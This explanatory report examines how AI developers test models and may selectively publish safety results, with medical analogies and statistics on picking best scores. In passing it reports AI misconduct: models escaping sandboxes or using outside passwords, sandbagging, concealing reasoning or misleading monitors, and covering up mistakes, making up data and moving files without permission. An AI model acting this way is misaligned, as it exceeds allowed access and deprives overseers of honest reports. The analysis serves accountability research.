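# Selective reporting of safety evaluations by AI developers: evidence, motives and remedies

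## How developers test models for safety and publish the results

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model can do harm, tends to do harm, or will do harm once someone gets past its safeguards. The companies that build the most capable models, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, test their own models before release. They publish results in a document that Anthropic and OpenAI call a system card and Google calls a model card. The company that sells a model therefore also chooses the tests, runs them and reports the results. Selective reporting occurs when actual or expected results affect what a company publishes, and the public record looks better than the full one.

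### The three kinds of safety evaluation

Evaluators mostly test a model's capabilities, its alignment (whether it behaves as its makers intend) or its safeguards. This division comes from *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the AAIMES Network, an international group of government bodies that test AI.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests what harmful things a model can do. Anthropic tested how many of 1,829 publicly known software flaws Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, could rediscover. The model found 89.6% of them, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A low score would be reassuring, because attackers can use the same skill to break into systems. But Anthropic also sells the model to people who defend systems, and a high score gives them a reason to buy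 it.

A behaviour evaluation tests what a model tends to do when nobody has asked it to misbehave. Anthropic ran Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security reports that the model used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. But suspicion of being tested also appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's output than in that of earlier Claude models, and Anthropic concedes that this makes the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict.

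A safeguard evaluation tests how well refusals, filters and monitoring hold up under attack, so a high score is reassuring. OpenAI planted malicious instructions in outside material that its model would read while working for a user, and measured how often the model resisted them. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a rate of 99.79%, up from 96.23%.

So readers need to know the kind of test to interpret a score. Lower scores are better on tests of dangerous capabilities, while higher scores are better on tests of safeguards. Lower is also better on most behaviour tests, which usually count misconduct, though some count compliance instead. Weak testing makes a model look safer in every case. A model given poor tools for a hard task will score low on capability, and a safeguard will hold if testers make little effort to break it.

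### Safety frameworks and their thresholds

A safety framework is a standing document that sets out which dangers a developer tests for and what it will do if a model crosses a threshold. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework and Google's the Frontier Safety Framework. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz treats the three as counterparts in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

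Many of the thresholds describe an ability in words without setting a score. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the label CB-1 covers abilities relevant to making known types of chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers new types. OpenAI uses the grades High and Critical. Its *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra describes a model at the Critical level in cybersecurity as one that can, with suitable tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and devise ways to exploit them, without a person steering each step.

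When a model crosses a threshold, its developer should take the measures it committed to beforehand. When OpenAI determined that Astra might be Critical in cybersecurity, its framework called for safeguards even on internal use. OpenAI encrypted the saved versions of the model, monitored all work in which the model used tools, made alignment tests a condition of internal use and paused any work that did not comply. For the launch, it planned to give a group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions first. Anthropic determined that Opus 5.5 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and released it with the biological safeguards already used on two earlier models.

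The developer sets these thresholds and can change them. According to thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.8*, Anthropic once defined its threshold for new weapons as significant help to threat actors, and later narrowed it to the ability to substitute for scarce human experts. Anthropic described the change as a revision in its policy but as a clarification in the system card. In thezvi's view, the new threshold is strictly harder to cross, so the change weakens the policy.

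### From test to publication

One of the biology exercises that Anthropic ran with Mythos 5.2 can serve to follow a result from the laboratory to the public.

A developer first chooses which risks to test for. Anthropic, for example, wanted to know whether the model had reached CB-2. Where no statute applies, the developer makes this choice alone, and developers choose differently. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared eight of them in late 2025. Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro for biological, chemical, nuclear and radiological risks, while Anthropic had run no chemical tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. The institute found no mention of cybersecurity tests by DeepSeek, Z.ai or Alibaba, which may have run none or may not have published them.

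*Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes the system card's description of a test Anthropic chose. Sixteen participants worked with the model on a scenario about bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen on a scenario about rare earths. Graders then assessed their reports. Developers often bring in specialists to build such tests, as Anthropic did with the biosecurity group SecureBio for Sonnet 4.5, but the developer still decides which tests to commission and use.

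The developer also decides which version of the model to test. A model changes throughout training, and the checkpoint, or saved version, that is tested may not be the one customers get. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do on their own, received an early version of the model behind Mythos 5.2 that was better at AI research than the released one. Testing it therefore overstated the released model's danger. Testing a weaker checkpoint would understate it. Developers can also change a model in response to test results. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, recounts from the model's card that OpenAI saw GPT-6.2 become easier to manipulate into giving forbidden help and then adjusted what the model refuses.

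Elicitation means the prompts, tools, training and number of attempts that a tester uses to bring out what a model can do, including settings that look minor. In an August 2026 update to its GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI said it ran safety tests, such as those on disallowed content, at the lowest reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. It ran capability tests at the highest setting to find the upper limit. Developers can also test before they add safeguards (pre-mitigation) or afterwards (post-mitigation). For some capability tests, Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" variant, a model with reduced safety training, so that refusals are not mistaken for inability. In the biology exercise, teams reported significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the software around the model. Such problems can lower a score, and a low score on this test suggests less risk.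 Developers also decide how to handle elicitation in any test they run themselves.

The results were mixed. No report scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, but graders estimated that reproducing the work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In the bacteriophage scenario, 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Margins of error are also wide with groups of 16. AAIMES Network gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. Its 95% confidence interval, a measure of how much the score might vary on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%. Anthropic alone decides how to score the exercise and how much weight to give each figure.

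The developer then compares the evidence with the threshold. thezvi describes this step as collecting a lot of data and making a judgement call. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2. thezvi agreed, but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the answer. OpenAI sorts its tests more formally. It decides which evaluations to use in assessing each threshold, and the headings in its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) separate these from "additional informational assessments".

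Developers also make the release decision internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before public release. An in-house Safety Advisory Group may review the conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. These reviews can stop a release. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 because it did not stay within its authorised scope well enough. Developers sometimes involve outsiders before release. OpenAI showed the US government what GPT-5.6 could do before launch and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of trusted partners, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026).

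Anthropic wrote the system card for Mythos 5.2, so it decided which figures from the exercise to print and what to say about them. The launch announcement came last, and there too the developer decides what to include. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) opens with paragraphs about software migrations, black holes, a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and a lower price. "Safety and alignment" is the sixth of its eight headings.

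### What a system card contains

System cards have grown to book length. The GPT-6 Astra card, which OpenAI published on the model's launch day, 3 September 2026, begins with a summary of a few pages, and OpenAI put the same points on a separate web page. The next chapters cover training data, internal use, responses to harmful requests, resistance to attack, health, hallucinations (false statements that the model presents as fact), alignment and "monitorability" (how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions). The chapter on the Preparedness Framework, which deals with the thresholds, does not start until page 71.

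The summary of Anthropic's card for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September 2026, begins with the tests under the company's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It then covers cybersecurity, safeguards and the model's conduct as an agent, carrying out tasks by itself on a computer. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.7 is 232 pages long, according to *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a summary on the technology site allthings.how. Google splits the material for Gemini 4 Argon between a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report.

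Each company writes and publishes its own card, which may include contributions from outsiders. The Astra card, for example, has sections on tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute and by Apollo Research, which studies deception in AI models. OpenAI can revise a card after publication and logs the changes publicly. Within three weeks of the Astra launch, it had corrected health scores from a misconfigured test, removed a chart it thought confusing, and added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability.

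Both cards include unfavourable results. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5, tested as an agent without its production safeguards, refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Readers cannot tell from the cards whether the developers left out other results. Long documents can also be unclear. In Google's 217 pages, thezvi often found scores with no way to tell what they meant.

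### Who relies on the reports, and why few can repeat the tests

Few people read a 200-page report, and much of the audience gets the results second-hand. Journalists pass on the ratings, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) does with the grades OpenAI gave its own models. Business customers need to know how a new model affects their security, and PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* tells banks to assume that attackers now have the same tools as defenders. Regulators use evaluation reports to assess risks and compare systems. Researchers look for flaws in the methods.

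Most of these readers cannot rerun the tests to check the results, in part for good reasons. AAIMES Network advises evaluators to be as open as they can but to withhold three kinds of material. A question set on weapons or cyberattacks may contain dangerous instructions. A full account of how testers broke a safeguard would teach others to do it. A published test can end up in the training data of later models, which then score well because they have seen the answers. The network suggests sharing sensitive details with vetted parties, such as government institutes, and telling everyone else how the evaluator built and validated the test.

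Much of the test material is private. The Future of Life Institute lists 23 hacking challenges that Anthropic developed with the security firm Irregular, and an unpublished set of laboratory questions that OpenAI used on GPT-5. Gray Swan (2026), a testing firm, also says that much of the leading AI developers' evaluation data is private. The firm had an interest in saying so because it was promoting its own public test results, but the institute's list supports the claim.

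Even an outsider who had the test questions would often lack access to the model that was tested. The public cannot use a helpful-only variant, an early checkpoint or a version without safeguards, and organisations have to apply for access to Mythos 5.2. Comparing scores from successive cards is a poor substitute for rerunning the tests. OpenAI cautions that its graders, datasets and policies change over time, and that readers should not generally treat scores from earlier cards as directly comparable with new ones.

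## What counts as selective reporting, and what would prove it

A system card with only accurate figures can still mislead if the developer would have left out worse ones. Medical researchers have long studied the same problem in drug trials. Dwan, Williamson and colleagues (2013), in *Guidance to detect, evaluate and prevent the problem of selective reporting*, write that selective reporting bias occurs when researchers use the results to decide what to include in a report. McGauran, Wieseler and colleagues (2010), in *Reporting bias in medical research*, list seven forms of reporting bias, including non-publication, delay and publication in a journal that is harder to find. They define each form as depending on the "nature and direction" of the results.

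By the same idea, any item in a safety report is selectively reported if the developer would have left it out, moved it or worded it differently had the result gone the other way. For example, GPT-6 Astra resisted planted instructions 99.79% of the time, an improvement on the earlier model. If OpenAI would have dropped the figure or moved it to an appendix had the rate fallen to 90%, its reporting was selective, even though 99.79% is correct. If it would have printed the 90% in the same part of the card, with the same comparison, its reporting was not selective, however flattering the real number is.

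Reporting can be selective without any intent to deceive, because what matters is how the developer decides what to publish. A team that rechecks every bad result and accepts every good one will publish a record that looks too good. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (2024), the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan also warns that exaggerated claims are not necessarily deliberate, because it is hard to know how well models perform.

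### The forms it takes

McGauran and colleagues leave bias in study design out of their review. For AI safety, the definition of selective reporting should include it, because developers mostly choose their own tests and can often guess the outcome. Test selection happens before a developer knows the result, when it picks the test, model version or test conditions that it expects to look good. In result selection, the developer already knows the result is bad and omits it, delays it, obscures it with a reassuring summary, or changes the criterion it had promised to use.

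The clearest AI examples concern capability benchmarks, which outsiders can often rerun. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o in 2024, it reported results on only six of the ten standard benchmarks that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 Opus. Chan wonders whether GPT-4o did worse than Opus on the others. OpenAI also reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. It had prompted GPT-4o to reason step by step, but not the models it was compared with. Under the same conditions as those models, GPT-4o scored 87.2%.

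Meta's Llama 4, released in April 2025, is an example of a developer choosing which version of a model to have scored. Meta entered a version of its Maverick model on LM Arena (also called Chatbot Arena), a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Birchtree's *Meta got tricky with LLM benchmarks* quotes a TechCrunch report that this version differed from the one widely available to developers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site in a single month before the release. The site let some developers withhold scores they did not like. A developer that picks a version after seeing the scores has moved from selecting tests to selecting results, and the best of many scores tends to overstate how good the model is.

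Omission can mean leaving out a whole result or picking one analysis out of several. *Rethinking the assessment of risk of bias due to selective reporting* treats these as separate types of bias. McGauran and colleagues describe a lawsuit in which New York's attorney general accused the drug company GlaxoSmithKline of leaving out whole results. The company had run at least five trials of the antidepressant paroxetine in children and adolescents and published one. The others did not show that the drug worked, and suggested that it might increase the risk of suicidal behaviour.

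Chan describes a possible case of selective analysis in OpenAI's study of whether GPT-4 helps people create biological weapons. OpenAI divided the work into five subtasks. Experts with GPT-4 did better on all five, and students with GPT-4 did better on three. Chan says the combined improvement is statistically significant for people with some expertise. OpenAI instead tested the five subtasks separately and applied a standard correction for multiple testing, which divides the significance threshold by five (from the usual 5% to 1%, for example). It reported no significant effect. The correction is legitimate when the hypotheses are separate, but Chan argues that these subtasks were parts of one task.

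Reporting a result late can matter as much as omitting it. In April 2001 the drug company Merck had internal analyses showing significantly more deaths among patients who took its painkiller rofecoxib in two Alzheimer's trials. McGauran and colleagues report that Merck neither told the US Food and Drug Administration nor published the finding promptly. A buried result is harder to spot because it does appear in print. Two of three trials of the drug gabapentin for bipolar disorder failed on their main measure. All three were published, but an expert report found "extensive spin" in the publications.

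*Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) cites a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds ratio, which compares the odds of bleeding in two groups and equals 1 when they are the same, ranged from 0.23 to 0.94. The same trial data could therefore support a claim of a large benefit or of almost none. AI developers can change the wording of a danger threshold in a similar way, as Anthropic did when it narrowed its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. But Prieto and colleagues stress that a mismatch between plan and report does not by itself establish bias. Judging whether there was bias also requires knowing when the change happened, what reason the researchers gave, whether they disclosed it and how it relates to the results.

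### What selective reporting is not

Weak testing is a fault in the test, regardless of what the developer publishes. DT Next's *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* carries a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who warned executives by email that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The emails are evidence that OpenAI rushed its testing, but they would be evidence of test selection only if OpenAI had kept its tests weak because it expected stronger ones to produce worse results.

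Training on test data also inflates scores, but the developer may not know it has happened and may publish every score it has. AAIMES Network recommends that evaluators keep part of each test private and compare scores on the private and public parts, which can reveal such training.

A model may also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. A developer that publishes the resulting misleading score may believe it is accurate. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too Dangerous* relays a related claim from November 2026. Insiders told Axios that some unreleased models had concealed how they reached their answers, or had given misleading explanations that would satisfy human monitors.

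Safetywashing means presenting something as evidence of safety when it is not, and a developer can do it while publishing everything. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a common format for evaluation reports, with a completeness score. It warns that developers may treat a high score as a sign of good testing, when the score measures only how well they documented their tests.

### Hard cases

Developers can legitimately withhold details for security, but doing so can overlap with selective reporting. A model's successful attempt at a biological weapons task may amount to instructions for attackers, while a failed attempt contains little worth hiding. Even a sincere security rule will therefore hide worrying results more often than reassuring ones. A developer can avoid most of this bias by withholding the model's answers but publishing the score and what it means for the developer's threshold.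 A developer that publishes its biology scores when the model fails, but cites security to withhold them when it succeeds, is reporting selectively even if the security concern is real.

Developers also retire benchmarks that every model now passes. AAIMES Network notes that such tests do little to tell models apart, which is a good reason to drop them. Dropping a safeguard test that every model passes deprives the public of good news, but a pass on a dangerous-capability test means that the model can do the harmful things the test covers, so dropping that test removes bad news. The developer can show that it is not hiding anything by setting the rule for retirement beforehand, publishing the last score and introducing a harder test. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) say that evaluators should report when an evaluation becomes obsolete. Their examples are changes to the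 model or to its use, but a developer could also name a score at which it will retire the test.

When a developer skips a test for fear of the result, there is no result to judge by, so test selection has to be defined by what the developer expected. It occurs when a developer skips a test that it would have run had it expected a good result. But developers also skip tests for innocent reasons, and outsiders can't tell the difference just from seeing that a test is missing. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten representatives of model developers for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*. One said that evaluations are often run only if they help product adoption, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator. Others pointed to a lack of good methods and a shortage of research staff.

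A developer that reports a bad result deep in a 200-page card has disclosed it, but may still have buried it. Readers can check where the developer put good results of the same kind. If high safeguard scores appear in the opening summary and low ones only in a late chapter, the placement probably depends on the results, but probably not if the summary leaves out all safeguard scores.

A developer might also overstate danger, for instance by highlighting a hacking test because the score makes its product look powerful. It might not have published the score if the model had done badly, so its choice depends on the result. But this case falls outside the definition because the public record makes the model look less safe than the full record would. The same developer could still report selectively elsewhere, by advertising hacking skill to customers while choosing reassuring tests for the chapter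 on risk.

### The missing denominator

To find out whether a developer reports selectively, an outsider would ideally have a list of every test it ran, with the results. Medicine has something close to this for some drugs, because companies submit trials to the FDA when they seek approval. McGauran and colleagues describe how Turner and colleagues compared the FDA's reviews of 74 antidepressant trials with the journal articles. The FDA viewed 38 trials as positive, and 37 of those were published. It viewed the other 36 as negative or questionable. Of these, 22 went unpublished, and 11 of the 14 published were presented as positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials appeared positive, while the FDA viewed 51% of all 74 trials as positive.

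No such list is public for AI safety tests. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who say that companies such as Anthropic conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. They also say that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour, in testing and in real use, and that many are not yet public. Anthropic has published some rates, including one in its card for Opus 5.5: the model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs, in scenarios where it could not finish the task any other way. But outsiders cannot compare that rate with the incidents under investigation, because they do not know how many runs produced those incidents.

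Turner and colleagues could make their comparison only because they had the FDA's reviews. For AI, the US government may hold some of the missing information. It asks developers for access to their most advanced models before release, under a voluntary framework that it has kept confidential. According to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, neither the government nor the companies have to release the results or say whether a company took part. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the administration later declined to produce key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached with a non-profit after a freedom-of-information lawsuit.

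Singh and colleagues could establish that Meta had tested 27 variants because the private tests took place on a website that anyone could use. Outsiders cannot observe tests run inside a company in this way. The tests also measured which answers people prefer, rather than safety. Several members of the team disclose that they work at Cohere, which competed on the same leaderboard.

Published reports often lack the context readers need to judge them. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports, by developers and outside organisations, on several features from 0 (no information) to 2 (comprehensive). The average score was 0.35 for information on the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for information on how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

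*Beneficial and harmful effects of antidepressants versus placebo*, a plan for a review of antidepressant trials, grades the risk of selective reporting as low, high or "some concerns". The reviewers use "some concerns" when they lack the information to rule selection out, and they expect to give most trials this grade because researchers seldom make their analysis plans available in enough detail. Most results in system cards would probably get the same grade.

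### How strong each kind of evidence is

Evidence of selective reporting may bear on its effect, which is that the published record looks better than the full one, or on the developer's intent to produce that effect. Few kinds of evidence bear on both.

Internal documents and admissions are the strongest evidence, because they can show what a developer knew when it decided what to publish. The Merck analyses became available through litigation. The closest counterpart in AI is a remark Yann LeCun made as he was leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist. The Decoder quotes him telling the Financial Times that Llama 4's "results were fudged a little bit", and reports that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. A Meta executive had earlier denied the accusations, according to Birchtree. LeCun had inside knowledge, but he was also launching his own AI company, and he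 was talking about capability scores. An admission like this is good evidence of intent, but it does not show how large the distortion was or whether the same company treats safety results the same way.

Anonymous accounts are weaker evidence because outsiders cannot check them. One developer told Reuel and colleagues that companies report nothing on environmental impact because they "don't want to make themselves look bad". The developer said directly that expected results affect what companies publish, but named no company and was discussing environmental impact, which the safety evaluations in most system cards do not cover.

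Outside measurements that disagree with a developer's figure are the best evidence that the developer's choices affected the result. The two MMLU scores for GPT-4o show that the choice of conditions changed the score by 1.5 percentage points. Such disagreements are weak evidence of intent, and they can also arise because the outsider used another version of the model or put less effort into elicitation. Reanalysis is also weak evidence of intent. Chan's reading of the GPT-4 study shows that another reasonable method leads to a more worrying conclusion, but it doesn't show whether OpenAI chose its correction before or after seeing the data.

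If a developer promises a report and does not publish it, that is evidence of an omission, but the reason may be a delay, a cancelled product or a bad result. In medicine, researchers can sometimes tell these apart by comparing the registered plan with the published outcome. Prieto and colleagues cite a 2009 study in which 19 of 23 changes to a trial's main outcome favoured statistically significant results, which is too lopsided to be accidental. Nobody can do this count for a missing AI report without knowing its results.

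Patterns across releases are the broadest evidence but also the weakest. Reuel and colleagues scored 186 reports that developers published with their models, from 0 to 3 for detail on social impacts such as bias, privacy and environmental costs. Meta reported on bias in detail for its early models but only vaguely for its latest. Reporting on environmental costs fell sharply after 2023. Developers had measured these costs before, so a lack of methods is a poor explanation for the fall. But the trend is uneven. Between the second and third quarters of 2025, the average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09, while the score for environmental costs fell from 0.27 to 0.18. Differences between companies are even harder to interpret. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded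 models on the sharing platform Hugging Face and found that the style of documentation depended mainly on who made the model. A thin report may therefore reflect a company's habits more than its results.

Publishing bad results is evidence against selective reporting. According to Mother Jones' *AI companies say they're investigating tens of thousands of rogue bot incidents* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in September 2026 six cases in which its models had behaved in unexpected or concerning ways, such as covering up mistakes, making up data and moving files onto the open internet without permission. This disclosure shows that OpenAI does not suppress every bad result, but it is weaker evidence about the incidents still under investigation, which OpenAI may publish later or leave out.

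## How much picking the best result can distort it

Any score on a limited number of prompts is partly luck, so a developer that runs several tests and publishes the best score tends to publish a lucky one. The size of the distortion depends on how noisy the test is and how many results the developer could choose from.

### The arithmetic of the best of several scores

Suppose a developer tests N checkpoints that are all equally good. Each measured score is the true rate plus a random error. If the test has n prompts and the model passes or fails each one, the typical size of the error (the standard error) is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true rate. With a few hundred prompts, the errors roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. On average, the highest of the N scores then exceeds the true rate by

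standard error × e(N),

where e(N) is the expected value of the highest of N independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

The multiplier e(N) comes from the distribution of the highest of N independent draws. If one draw falls below x with probability F(x), all N draws fall below x with probability F(x)^N. This is smaller than F(x), so the highest of several draws is more likely than a single draw to land above x. Singh and colleagues use this to prove that the best of two or more independent measurements is higher on average than a single one, whatever the shape of the distribution, as long as the measurements vary.

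If a model refuses 90% of harmful requests, its measured refusal rate on a test of 200 prompts has a standard error of 2.1 percentage points. A developer that tests ten checkpoints that all have this refusal rate and publishes the best score will report 93.3% on average. Readers would conclude that the model complies with 6.7% of harmful requests, a third less than the true rate of 10%.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the developer would pick the lowest score. Suppose the model's true score is 52%, the danger threshold is 50% and the test has 200 questions. The standard error is 3.5 points, so the true score is 0.57 standard errors above the threshold, and a single run scores below the threshold about 29% of the time. If the developer runs the test five times, the chance that at least one run scores below it is 1 − 0.714⁵, or about 81%. The lowest of the five scores is 47.9% on average.

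| Results to choose from | e(N) | Average best refusal rate (true rate 90%) | Chance that at least one run falls below the 50% threshold (true score 52%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 90.0% | 29% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 91.2% | 49% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 92.5% | 81% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 93.3% | 97% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 94.2% | over 99% |

An error of four points would matter little for a model with a true score of 70%, because even the lowest of five runs would almost certainly be above the threshold. Selection matters most when a model is close to a threshold, which is also when the developer has the most to gain from a lower score.

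Printing a margin of error does not correct for picking the best result, because the usual formula assumes a single test. A single test overshoots the true rate by more than 1.96 standard errors about 2.5% of the time, but the best of ten does so about 22% of the time.

### When the assumptions fail

These figures assume that the errors are independent and the checkpoints equally good. Neither is likely to hold exactly.

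Checkpoints tested on the same 200 prompts have partly shared errors. If the prompts happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, and picking the highest gains nothing from that shared rise. When the errors of any two checkpoints have a correlation of r, the gain from picking the highest score is multiplied by √(1 − r). With a correlation of 0.5, the best of ten averages 92.3% instead of 93.3%. With a correlation of 1, all the scores are the same, so the gain is zero.

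Checkpoints also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score tends to be better as well as luckier. Suppose that the true refusal rates average 90% but vary with a standard deviation of 2.1 points, the same as the standard error. The highest-scoring of ten checkpoints then scores 94.6% on average, but its true rate averages 92.3%, so only half of the gain is real. Users get that real improvement only if the developer releases the checkpoint it picked.

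A developer can remove this distortion by retesting the chosen checkpoint on new prompts and publishing only the second result. A larger test also reduces it. With 2,000 prompts instead of 200, the best score among ten equally good checkpoints averages 91.0%.

### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of developers choosing among many scores is Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena, then Arena), the voting website where Meta entered its special version of Llama 4. Its scores measure user preference, not safety, but the case shows how developers behaved when they could test many versions of a model privately and publish only one score.

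The site converts votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method that gives each competitor a strength and predicts how often one beats another from the difference in their strengths. On the Arena's scale, a model that leads another by 100 points should win about 64% of their contests, and one that leads by 17 points should win about 52%.

Singh and colleagues used records of about 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers. The Arena appears to remove private tests from the data it releases, so the team also collected 5,864 contests from the site between January and March 2025. They asked the anonymous models who they were and who had trained them, and used the answers to assign each model to a developer. Besides Meta's 27 private variants, they found ten from Google and seven from Amazon, but none from academic laboratories. A separate leaderboard for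 models that interpret images had another 16 from Meta. The method is approximate, because several experimental systems from the Arena's own team identified themselves as ChatGPT.

According to the abstract of a later version by Singh and colleagues, the developer that tested 27 variants then released one model, which ranked second on the leaderboard. The researchers could not see the private variants' scores, so their count is good evidence that Meta had many results to choose from, but not that Meta chose its public model by Arena score or gained a particular number of points. The count is even weaker evidence about safety testing, where the same companies also control which scores become public but face different pressures.

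To estimate the possible gain, the team simulated the scores of up to 50 variants. It drew them from a normal distribution centred on 1,200, kept the highest, and averaged the result over 100 repetitions. With ten variants, the best score was about 100 points higher than with one. An appendix to the same paper gives a gain of 50 points from 20 variants. By the formula above, the first figure implies that variants' scores have a standard deviation of about 65 points, and the second implies about 27. The gain depends on the assumed spread, which the team could not measure for the private variants.

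The team also ran a live experiment in March 2025, submitting two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B without telling the Arena they were the same. One scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, and four other models ranked between them. It also submitted two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, both of which had done well in internal tests. These scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models in between. The identical copies show that luck alone can move a model several places, while the gap between the two 32B versions may also reflect a real difference in how much voters liked them.

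### The Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes most of this. It objects that the team left out the margins of error when comparing the identical copies. It gives the scores as 1,069 ± 27 and 1,054 with a margin of about 20, so the difference is within the expected noise. This is correct, but it doesn't answer the team's main point, which is that a developer with two noisy scores for the same model can publish the higher one.

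In its reply, the Arena also denied giving large companies special treatment. It said that any developer could test as many variants as the site had capacity for, and that larger companies submitted more because they built more. The Arena said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But that comparison leaves out Meta, which had 43 across the two leaderboards by Singh and colleagues' count. Cohere had also never tested privately before January 2025, and it submitted at least some of its variants as part of the team's research.

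The Arena says its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024. A passage that the blogger Willison (2024) quoted in April 2024 partly supports this, since it allowed developers to test unreleased models anonymously. But the passage does not mention testing several variants of one model, and the Arena promised in its reply that a future policy would state explicitly that all developers could do so. Private testing was therefore not secret, but a small developer could easily have missed that it was allowed to enter many variants and pick one.

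The Arena also defended itself in its first response by saying, "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," as quoted in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* (Willison, 2025). Willison was disappointed by this response because a developer can still test dozens of variants and release the one with the highest score. The rule does prevent a developer from claiming a score for a model it does not release.

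Even this narrower protection could fail, as it did with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), the Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its entry was a version customised to appeal to human voters. The Decoder reports that the ordinary version did significantly worse when it joined the leaderboard. People who downloaded the ordinary version did not get whatever real advantage the customised one had with voters.

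The reply is strongest on the size of the effect. In a technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, the Arena argued that the simulation's result came entirely from an arbitrary choice of spread, and that the simulation mixed up luck with real differences between variants. In its view, helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Arena's own simulation of identical variants found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

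The formula above gives a similar answer. Singh and colleagues put the standard error at about 6.3 points with 3,000 votes, so the best of 50 identical variants should gain about 14 points, and the best of 27 about 13. Their appendix gives 17.7 for 50 variants because it uses an approximation that is too high for so few variants. The two sides therefore roughly agree on the effect of luck, and the figure of 100 points greatly overstates it. But the noise can be larger in practice. If the Arena's margin of ±27 is a 95% interval, the standard error for that copy was about 14 points, and the best of 27 such scores would gain about 28.

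Most of the remaining disagreement is about real differences between variants. In one of the team's examples, variants' true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points. By the formula, the best of 50 would then gain about 47 points, only about four of them from luck. The rest would reflect a version that voters prefer, so the Arena is right that its score would be nearly accurate. Still, a developer with 50 attempts has an advantage over an equally capable one with a single attempt. Voters may also prefer things that don't make a model more useful. Willison notes that bulleted lists and answers of a particular length tend to do better.

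Private testing can bring a second advantage, because developers receive users' prompts along with the votes. The team trained three versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate against a Llama model from 23.5% to 49.9% on Arena-Hard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from the site. Its score on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam, fell slightly. LMArena objected that Arena-Hard uses an AI judge instead of human voters, so the result does not establish a gain on the live site. The experiment does show that training can make a model better at Arena-style questions without making it better in general.

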